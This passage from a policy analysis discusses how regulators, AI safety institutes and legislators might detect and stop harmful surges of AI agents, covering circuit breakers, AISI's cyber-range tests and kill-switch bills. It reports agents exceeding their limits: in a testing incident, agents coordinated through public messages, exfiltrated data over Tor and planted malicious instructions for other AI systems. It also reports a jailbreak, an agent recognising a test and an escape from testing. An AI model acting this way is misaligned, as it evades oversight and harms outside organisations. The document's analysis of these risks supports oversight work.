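Exchanges see orders on their own systems as they arrive, but firms have until 8 am on the next trading day to report to the audit trail, and corrections take several more days. The data therefore arrive too late to stop a crash, though investigators can use them to reconstruct one. The audit trail also excludes futures, where the flash crash began.

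The audit trail doesn't show what produced an order either. Suppose 200 investment funds trade through agents on the same model, and the agents all misread a central bank's statement as a reason to sell. The audit trail would show sales by 200 unrelated funds. European rules also require each firm to mark orders with a number for the algorithm behind them. But each firm numbers its own algorithms, so 200 firms using one model would still appear to use 200 different algorithms.

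Regulators could add the model to these records more easily than online shops could agree on an identifier for agents, because a common format and a legal duty to report already exist. The new information would need to arrive much sooner than the next morning to help during a crash. Prices do arrive in time, and they serve the same purpose as frequency on the grid.

### What the Bank of England has said about AI agents

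In early 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused UK financial regulators of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank of England disagreed in a letter published in April. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) describes the Bank's plan to use simulations to test for herding, in which many traders make the same move together.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, went further in her 30 June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She warned that AI agents could worsen a crisis by responding similarly to the same prompts or triggers, and asked whether markets need a safeguard, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that could slow or halt all trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. A news report carried by Euronext contrasted this with the Bank's years of insisting that existing frameworks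 were enough.

Breeden asked a question but did not propose a rule, threshold or date. She also cited evidence that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, so herding by trading agents remains a forecast. Existing circuit breakers would stop everyone from trading if prices fell far enough. A new safeguard would add most if it could stop only the agents using a faulty model, but exchanges would first need to know which orders came from that model.

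The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulated markets, to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Researchers can change one feature at a time in a simulation, which they can't do in a real crash. But simulated agents may not behave like the agents that firms build to trade with real money.

In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 14 July, an MP asked Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, who would be responsible if a bank's AI agent started cheating. Bailey replied that a human agent who exceeds instructions is normally liable, but an AI agent isn't a legal person, so the bank that uses it would probably be liable. He stressed that this was not a lawyer's opinion and that the question had hardly been tested. If he is right, banks have a reason to restrict their own agents, much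 as fear of liability has led some US banks to block their customers' agents.

On 30 September, Bailey published an essay arguing that society must keep the ability to intervene in frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Ingham (2026), in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*, reports that Bailey wanted rigorous testing before and after release and did not think formal regulation was the right place to start. Regulators could later turn the test results into standards for the financial system, according to Dina (2026), in *‘Not everybody always wins’*. The headline of Popowicz (2026), *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, is more specific than the passages that Ingham and Dina quote, in which Bailey asks for a general power to intervene and doesn't describe a switch.

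The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, separately said in September that the risks had grown since the summer. It named AI as one cause, alongside the renewed conflict in the Middle East. Part of the concern about AI was financial, as companies had issued about $450 billion of AI-related debt worldwide by early September, more than double the total for 2025.

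The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how UK financial firms behave, prefers to apply its existing rules to AI, and said in 2025 that it planned no extra regulations. The existing rules make named senior managers answerable for parts of a firm's business, and require firms that trade with AI to test their algorithms and be able to cancel their orders. These duties apply to each firm separately, so if every firm's agent works as intended, all the firms can comply even while their agents sell at the same time.

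The UK is also starting to supervise technology companies on which the financial system depends. MPs heard in July that the Bank's Prudential Regulation Authority would supervise the first four. The regime could give regulators a better view of shared suppliers, though the Bank's witness described it as a matter of operational resilience, meaning keeping services running. The Treasury also plans to consult on payments by AI agents. By early December 2026, neither the Bank nor the FCA appeared to have proposed a limit on trading by AI agents.

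### Do halts make panics worse?

China introduced a rule for halting the whole stock market on 4 January 2016, and the regulator suspended it on the evening of the fourth trading day. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. Prices fell past both thresholds on the first day and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening.

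Critics of trading halts say that they create a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell because they expect a halt. If the index is down 6% and trading will end for the day at 7%, every investor who needs cash that day should sell immediately, before the market closes.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this effect mathematically. In the model, investors who have borrowed to buy shares can't reduce their holdings during a halt, so they cut back as the threshold approaches. This makes prices more volatile and the halt more likely. Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) also found signs that traders in New York hurried to trade before a market-wide halt in October 1997.

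Supporters of halts can reply that China set its thresholds too close together. After the first halt, prices had to fall only another 2.1% to close the market, so investors knew they might have little time left to sell. In the US, prices would have to fall another 14% after the first halt. The selling in China also had causes other than the halts. Investors expected a ban on sales by large shareholders to end that week. Shanghai's main index also fell more than 5% on 11 January, after the regulator had removed the halts.

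The US record is better, with no repeat of what happened in China. The S&P 500 triggered the 7% halt on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, but never reached the 13% threshold. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. However, the exchanges were judging their own rules, and the US central bank was also taking emergency action that month, so it is hard to say how much the halts helped.

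The magnet effect could be stronger among AI agents, which can calculate how close a threshold is and act immediately. If the second timber supplier announced that it would close after 4,000 orders, an agent that saw the total reach 3,500 would have a good reason to order at once. A supplier could weaken this incentive by slowing orders gradually or by keeping the exact limit secret. CME's pause in 2010 depended partly on stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. Traders couldn't see one another's stop orders, so the pause was hard to anticipate.

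### Why the model does not extend by itself

Exchanges can halt trading because they own the venues where it happens, and US law requires them to halt together. A timber supplier, by contrast, can close only its own website, and if all the suppliers agreed to stop selling at once, a competition regulator might suspect a cartel.

Exchanges also don't have to tell agents from people, because a trading halt stops both. That is tolerable when everyone affected has come to trade, but a website that blocked everyone during a surge in traffic would turn away people who had nothing to do with the surge.

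Exchanges can all use share prices to decide when to halt trading. Timber suppliers, however, often sell from a fixed price list, so their prices might not change until long after the timber had run out. Agents that book clinic appointments or write software may not affect any price. A balancing authority would have to choose a different measure for each kind of work, such as orders or bookings per minute, and decide what counts as abnormal.

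A halted trade can usually wait. During a 15-minute pause, the seller still owns the shares and the buyer still has the money, though someone who needs cash that day may suffer. But an agent may be paused halfway through a task. If the furniture maker's agent has cancelled one order but not yet placed the next, another buyer may take the remaining timber during the pause.

Broker-level checks would be easier to copy, because they don't need a common price or a single marketplace. A payment firm could refuse any purchase above the furniture maker's limit, or block an agent that repeated the same order. These checks would catch a failure like Knight's, in which one company's software places an order thousands of times, but not 5,000 agents with separate owners that each place one order within their limits.

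## What can AI safety institutes and cyber agencies do?

AI safety institutes and cyber agencies could each be part of a balancing authority for agents, though neither can order a private company to slow its agents down. Safety institutes, the public bodies that test AI models, also can't punish the companies that make the models for withholding information, as financial regulators can punish banks. Cyber agencies, which help organisations prevent and recover from attacks, know less about models but deal with live incidents around the clock.

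### Access by agreement

The UK set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. It had more than 30 researchers in May 2024 and now has more than 100 technical specialists, as the AI minister Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce. CAISI looks mainly for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Tech Jack Solutions cites CAISI's director as saying that it has completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations.

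Both institutes see unreleased models because developers agree to show them. Country News describes AISI's access as voluntary, and the government seems to have to work to keep it. In October 2026, Narayan said that the government had spent several weeks working with AI companies and the US government to "retain access" to models before release, including at a gathering that the King hosted in Scotland. Ministers would probably not have needed to do this if the law guaranteed access.

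President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 also relies on consent. It asks developers to let the government examine certain advanced models up to 30 days before release. After consulting other agencies, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models to include, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). The NSA also runs classified benchmarks under the order (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* notes that companies can choose when and how to take part, although one that refuses might face criticism if its model later does harm. The White House met AI companies on 4 August to discuss the details, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

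Even if this review were compulsory, it would end the day the model went on sale, which is when its population of agents starts to grow.

Institutes can test open-weight models without permission. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. AISI has found that two recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that finds a dangerous cyber skill in a closed model may therefore have only about half a year before people can get the same skill from a model that no provider can switch off.

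### Twelve break-ins in twelve attempts

AISI's test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much an institute can establish about a model. From 10 to 13 November 2026, AISI had a pre-release version attack Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional research company. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure.

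The network had separate corporate, management and research sections. The model started without an account on the network, using a computer that could reach it. To succeed, the model had to obtain the scrambled password of the main administrator in the research section. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, this one had no deliberate weakness for models to find.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, also succeeded in every run it finished, but its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

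GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate on this network is probably above 78%. If the runs are independent, a model with a true rate of 78% would succeed 12 times out of 12 only about one time in 20 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for the model's cyber abilities.

The success rate against a real company could be very different. AISI notes that it had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the model a better starting position than intended (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). But a larger budget or a human helper might have made the attacks more effective.

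For a balancing authority, the bigger gap is that the test did not cover how the model was being used. AISI published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model. During those two weeks, deployers could give it tools, passwords and payment accounts. The test could not show how many agents were running on the model on the day of publication, what they were working on or whether they would react alike to the same event.

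### Why an average can hide a surge

Testing one agent at a time can miss a surge even when the test covers exactly the right task. Suppose an institute gives a purchasing agent 200 differently worded notices from suppliers, once each, and the agent wrongly cancels its order four times. Its error rate is 2%. The model then goes on sale, and 5,000 agents with separate owners all receive the same new notice. The 2% could have either of two causes:

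- **Chance.** The model has a 2% chance of misreading any notice. About 100 of the 5,000 agents will cancel, and the number will rarely exceed 120.
- **Wording.** The model always misreads 2% of wordings and never misreads the rest. Usually no agent will cancel, but one notice in 50 will make all 5,000 cancel at once.

Both cases average 100 cancellations per notice and get the same test score, but only the second floods another supplier with orders. The institute could tell them apart by giving the agent each notice 50 times, which would take 10,000 runs instead of 200. That might be affordable for a short purchasing task, but 10,000 attacks on Zero Energy, at $168 a run, would cost nearly $1.7 million.

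The result would still go out of date, because deployers write their own instructions for their agents and a provider can change how a model behaves after release, as Anthropic did with Claude Code in the spring of 2026. Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. AISI reported in April 2026 that OpenClaw, an open-source agent running in one of its sandboxes, had identified the institute by name despite countermeasures.

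### Notes left for other agents

In July 2026, AISI saw agents influence one another during the hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations. AISI had not designed the exercise to study such influence.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. One organisation was running all of the agents, as with the message board that OpenAI's agents used, so this is weak evidence about customers' agents.

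The same report describes a more direct way for one owner's agent to influence another's. An agent tried to plant malicious instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might find and follow them. AISI found no resulting harm, but if such an attempt succeeded, agents with unrelated owners could start acting alike even if they ran on different models.

AISI has also studied the use of agents on a large scale by analysing 177,000 tools made for them. This can show what kinds of work people want agents to do, but not how many agents are using the tools at a given moment. Similarly, a grid operator couldn't work out how many car chargers are in use from the number sold.

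AISI also tries to defeat the monitors that AI companies use on their own systems, and this work may be more useful to a balancing authority. If the authority had to rely on providers to report surges, an institute could test the providers' monitors without collecting live data itself.

The July incident also tested AISI's ability to respond. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. AISI could stop the agents so quickly because it was running them, and it would have to ask the provider to stop anyone else's.

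### What cyber agencies can ask for and order

Cyber agencies have more practice with problems that affect computer systems with many different owners. The first national-scale incident-response team, at Carnegie Mellon University, dates from 1988, when a self-copying program called the Morris worm spread through thousands of computers belonging to separate organisations. Such teams collect reports, work out what the victims have in common and pass on warnings.

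The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has begun to identify patterns in attacks using AI agents that a single victim could not see. On 24 November 2026 it reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported attackers using software that lets AI agents carry out hacking tasks, and the NCSC said the most prominent such program was Artex. The NCSC attributed much of the attackers' lower costs to open-weight models and illegal resellers of model access, which providers would struggle to cut off.

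This method depends on victims realising they have been attacked. When 5,000 purchasing agents flood the second timber supplier, nobody has broken into its systems, so the supplier would have little reason to call a cyber agency. It might complain to its web company or customers instead.

The NCSC can warn organisations, advise them and ask internet companies to take down malicious sites. It cannot fine companies or compel them to act, because sector regulators hold those powers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has somewhat more authority. It administers binding operational directives, which oblige civilian federal agencies to fix security problems. King & Spalding report that the June executive order called for new directives within 30 days. CISA can also subpoena internet providers to find out who owns a vulnerable device connected with critical infrastructure.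 A directive could make a federal department switch off its own agents, but it would not bind the furniture maker.

A request may be enough when everyone agrees that something is wrong. For example, GitHub worked with AISI to remove what the agents had left on its site in July. Persuading four model providers to slow thousands of paying customers who have broken no rule would be much harder.

### The UK's plan for agent incidents

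In a statement on 12 October 2026, Narayan promised a "specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving agentic AI". The Cabinet Office is working on it with the NCSC, AISI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. When agents cause serious harm, the government wants to be able to find out quickly what went wrong, contain the risks and support the people affected.

Narayan described the work as "first steps" towards a plan, but did not specify the team's size or a starting date, or mention any power to order anyone to stop an agent. Without such a power, containing the risks would depend on providers, hosts and platforms cooperating.

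On 23 October AISI published an analysis of why Claude Mythos 5 had attempted its attack in July, and in November the NCSC issued its warning about agents. The government is also considering using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to improve the reporting of near misses. These reports could help with a problem that no single deployer can see, provided that the definition of a near miss covers agents that follow their instructions but still cause trouble together.

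### Should an institute give orders?

The main argument for giving AISI operational duties is speed. During an incident, someone has to judge whether thousands of odd actions share a cause in one model, and AISI's staff are probably better placed to do that than anyone else in the UK government. AISI may have tested a new model weeks before the emergency, while a separate team would have to learn about it during the emergency.

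But AISI could lose some of the access that gives it this knowledge. OpenAI let it test GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off. A developer that expected the results to be used to order its model shut down would have a reason to keep the safeguards on or send the model late. AISI might also be slow to accept that a model was causing an emergency if it had raised no concerns about that model before release. AISI recognised a similar conflict of interest after its own incident in July and planned an independent review by METR.

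Operational work would also take people away from testing. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about four and a half people working 37-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays. Ten such posts would need about 45 people, nearly half of AISI's technical specialists if it has just over 100.

Bank supervisors have both confidential access and the power to punish, because banks are legally required to cooperate. The worry about losing cooperation therefore applies mainly to voluntary access, and a law requiring access would reduce it. The UK would find such a law difficult to use on its own, since most leading developers are American and could respond by releasing their models later in Britain.

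As long as access is voluntary, AISI should probably not give the orders during incidents, but that is a weak reason to exclude it altogether. In US aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and makes recommendations, while the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft. AISI could similarly keep a few specialists on call to advise the NCSC, which already has staff on duty at night. These specialists could judge whether a shared model was the likely cause of a surge, but only if model providers sent them current traffic figures within minutes.

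## Who has the legal power to order AI agents stopped?

The European Commission can make a provider withdraw an AI model from the EU market, and in June 2026 the US government used export law to force two models offline worldwide. Both powers act on one provider's model at a time, and neither was written for populations of agents. The main US proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give officials clearer power to stop a model, but it would probably not apply to harm that agents with many different owners cause together.

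### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Department of Commerce sent it a letter telling it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban covered the company's own foreign employees.

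The letter allowed Americans to keep using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. LBC reported that Amazon's cloud unit said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Mythos had gone only to a small group of cybersecurity partners, but Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Deployers running agents on Fable lost the model at the same time as people using it to chat. Anthropic's older models remained available.

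The government acted because Amazon researchers reported a way to jailbreak Fable, or get past its safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, while Anthropic called the technique narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. Sacks also said that the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

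*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when the company later tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if it is right, the order kept very little from attackers, who could get the same help from models that stayed on sale. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other companies' models with comparable skills.

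On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos again. On 30 June, it withdrew the letter, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that neither model required a licence any longer, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research.

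This order is the closest any government has come to switching off an agent population. It was fast but very crude. The concern was one technique for finding software flaws, but the order sorted people by nationality, so a bakery in Ohio lost its agent too. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no trusted process for evaluating such risks and no proportionate remedies when it finds one. A grid operator in the same position would have several smaller steps to try and a written rule for when to take each.

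### Is using a model an export?

The letter was of a type called "is informed". BIS, the US export-control agency, can use one to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether the power extends to people using a model over the internet. The regulation the letter cited concerns military-intelligence use by people from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the order covered every foreign national, including, for example, a Canadian furniture maker.

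More fundamentally, letting a foreigner use Fable may not count as an "export". US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But Fable's users send prompts and get answers, and never receive the model's parameters or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it.

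The government's best reply would be that enough use of a model might amount to taking the technology, because of distillation. A rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. The essay counters that engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules don't count giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export.

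Rozenshtein is more generous to the government and calls the legal framework at least plausible, since some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology. But he also points out that in January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Congress would hardly need that bill if existing law clearly covered such use. The doubters seem to have the better argument. A lawsuit filed on 23 June raised that argument in court, but the government withdrew the controls a week later, so the judges may never have to rule on it.

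Anthropic disagreed with the order, whose legal basis was weak, but obeyed it the same evening. Next time, a company with less to lose from a dispute with the US government might keep its model running and go to court. Also, export law applies only when a foreign party is involved. If an American provider's model misled thousands of American firms' purchasing agents, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have no export to license.

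### Recalls in Europe and deadlines for reports

The European Commission's power has a firmer legal basis. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider comply with the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

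The Commission can demand changes to a model before an accident happens if its evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach and by harm that can spread at scale through the companies that build on it, which comes close to describing an agent population. The Act therefore suits a fault in one widely used model better than export law does.

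The Commission's recall power is poorly suited to a surge. The Commission would normally evaluate the model first and may then hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider. Those steps make sense before a recall, but the purchasing agents finish their orders in 30 seconds. If the agents ran on four providers' models, the Commission would need a case against each provider. A recall would also cover only the EU.

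California and New York require developers to report serious incidents. Their deadlines set a limit on how late the authorities may hear about a problem:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | In force for companies that signed it | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and 5 to 15 days for other incidents |
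| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in committee | 15 days |

None of these deadlines would have helped Hugging Face. OpenAI went public the day after it connected its agents to the breach, sooner than any of these rules would have required. The delay came earlier, while nobody knew whose agents they were. Under California's rules, a loss of control is also reportable only if it causes death or injury, so the breach might not have qualified on that ground.

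The state rules may not last in their present form. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas including incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). On 19 November, one of its sponsors published an outline of a revised bill that would instead keep state laws stricter than the federal one. The revised bill had not appeared by late November.

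### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. The details here come from the 13 July print of the bill, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

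The law covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company if the company runs such a system, offers it to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The furniture maker is therefore exempt, but a cloud company that resells a large model might not be. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a provider that launched its first model in January and earned $2 billion by December would be exempt all year. The Department of Homeland Security could revise both definitions annually.

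A company would have to be able to stop the model from answering, cut off users' access, and shut the system down. It would also need the power to suspend a particular account, user or "use pattern" that the company or the government identifies as risky. This last power matters most for agents, because only it could stop purchasing agents without stopping everyone else.

When writing the rules, the department would have to consider a graded framework for responding to evidence of a credible risk, though it would not have to adopt one. Its steps, which stop short of a shutdown, include slowing the model, cutting its computing power, disabling one capability, and moving work that depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version. The department would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

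The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, the US cyber agency, could issue an emergency order requiring a company to act after a "covered incident". The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement. The company would have to obey as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its records, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. The department would then verify compliance and report to Congress.

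The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to reply. No reply would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force meanwhile, and the company could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. If the June order had followed this timetable, Anthropic would have had an answer by 19 June at the latest, 11 days before the controls ended.

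The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that barely meets the revenue test takes in about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the higher fine would cost it about two weeks' revenue for each day of violation. For a company earning $50 billion a year, the same fine is about 15% of daily revenue, so keeping the model running might still be profitable. The department could, however, ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which would be harder for the company to treat as a business expense.

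### What counts as an incident

An emergency order depends on the definition of a covered incident, which has four parts:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
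- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only one part requires harm. Read literally, the last part could cover the invoice agent in OpenAI's security guide that tries to renew a subscription without permission. A Secretary would be unlikely to shut down a model over a subscription, and any order would have to be proportionate. But the wording would give officials a pretext to act against almost any provider, because agents do unintended things every day.

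The definition also covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. The Hugging Face breach began during such a test. OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was structured testing. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet. The bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so either side might win. Broadband Breakfast also notes that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, but most of the agents' activity came from a model that OpenAI had not released.

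This is awkward for the sponsors because their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), lists the breach as one of two incidents whose problems the bill addresses.

The exclusion has a purpose, because developers test models by provoking bad behaviour and might test less if they had to report every success. But it could remove the most useful warnings. If the escape that an OpenAI team observed around 26 May had counted as an incident, the 15-day deadline would have required OpenAI to report it to the government by about 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. A better rule would end the exclusion as soon as a system under test affects anything outside the test.

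The sponsors' other example, the June export case, helped to inspire the bill but doesn't fit it well either. Amazon's researchers were testing Fable, nobody reported any damage, and the model had not resisted a shutdown. The Department of Homeland Security would have had to argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend, and that the researchers' work was not structured testing. On the facts Anthropic describes, the bill probably wouldn't have authorised the June order.

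### Small acts on five providers' models

Suppose a false rumour of a timber shortage spreads one morning. Five providers each serve 20,000 purchasing agents, all with different owners. Every agent follows its instructions to avoid running out and orders an extra month's stock. Builders who can't get timber stop work, and their losses average $1,500 for each extra order, or $150 million in all.

The bill's $100 million damage threshold applies to each covered system separately. The agents on each provider's model caused $30 million of damage, so none reaches the threshold, even though the total is well above it. If all 100,000 agents had run on one model, the same losses would have exceeded the threshold.

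They would still not meet the part of the bill's definition that refers to conduct a developer or operator did not intend, because every owner wanted an agent that bought timber before it ran out. Nobody intended the shortage, but it was an effect of that conduct, not the conduct itself. The other parts of the definition don't apply either, because no agent disobeyed, hid anything or resisted a shutdown. The Secretary could ask the five providers to help voluntarily, as anyone can now.

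Congress could let the department add up damage across systems. Dropping the requirement that something malfunctioned would be harder. Grid operators have no such requirement and correct a surge even when every charger is working, but they can judge by the grid's frequency. If officials could slow agents whenever lawful purchases had bad effects in total, they would need a similarly objective measure to avoid simply regulating the timber market.

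### Orders and relays

The bill's emergency power starts when an incident "has occurred". Somebody has to notice the incident, identify the model, and persuade the Secretary, who consults two other officials before sending the company an order. The company then has to carry it out. The grid's relays work without these steps because people made the decisions beforehand.

The comparison is a little unfair, because a relay also acts only after something has gone wrong. A stop order can be useful when harm continues for days. Agents were active against Hugging Face for more than four days, and a stop order on the first day would have prevented most of the damage if anyone had known where to send it. But it could not stop timber purchases that are complete before an official has read the first complaint.

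For fast events, the graded framework is more promising than the emergency power. The department could write a rule that makes providers automatically slow a type of activity when it passes a preset level, such as ten times the normal number of purchases in a minute, and review the case afterwards. No official would have to decide anything during the surge. Exchanges halt trading in a similar way. But five providers could each stay below the level while their agents together bought everything on the market.

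### California and the United Kingdom

On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an executive order on AI safety. *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026) says the order will advance the creation of a kill switch. According to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026), the order directs state agencies to draft new safety rules and revives an idea from SB 1047, a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down.

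The preamble of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to AI agents working "at times independently and at times collectively" to defeat companies' security protocols. Official documents rarely treat agents acting together as a problem in its own right. But the September order is better understood as preparation for a kill switch, because a governor's order directs state agencies, and creating a new power to shut down private companies' models would normally take a law. Governor Newsom also leaves office in January 2027, and the next governor could drop the plan.

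The UK debate has focused on shutting down data centres. Amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would have let ministers order this in an AI emergency. The government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) gives one argument against a kill switch, which is that Britain would remain exposed to superintelligent systems built in the United States.

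That argument is sound for the most extreme danger, since a British order has no force over a server in Virginia. It is weaker for ordinary agents, because Britain could order an American provider to stop serving British customers, much as the US letter in June applied to foreign customers. Closing a British data centre instead would harm many unrelated customers.

Another proposal for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover only loss of control of an AI agent. This is better targeted than a power over whole buildings, and it might suit a case like the Hugging Face breach. Like the American bill, it would have trouble with the timber shortage, because every agent stayed under its owner's control. The bill was not yet law in early December, so for now no British minister has either power.

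### Who decides, and on what grounds?

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The June case supports all three points. A department that regulates exports made the decision, the order removed far more than the government was worried about, and the letter gave no specific account of the danger.

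Politics made it worse, because the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Rozenshtein doesn't conclude that the order was revenge, but he describes it as a letter without standards, based on disputed facts and sent amid personal conflict. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process "grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for protection against political favouritism days before the letter came.

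Lieu replies that the present situation is the arbitrary one. His office calls the use of export law in June awkward, and he argues that the government needs clear authority and a clear process. Moran argues more simply that people should keep control of the technology they build. The bill does name the official who decides, and it adds an appeal, a court and a report to Congress. The sponsors address what gets shut off by pointing to the graded response, from a slowdown to a full shutdown.

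These are improvements on an unexplained letter, but they make it clearer who can order a stop than when, because the loss-of-control clause is so broad that the Secretary could find an incident nearly anywhere. The bill also exempts what companies tell the department from freedom of information laws. There are good security reasons for this exemption, but it would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether an order was justified.

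The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. A voter could easily support that requirement without wanting a cabinet secretary to decide when to shut them down.

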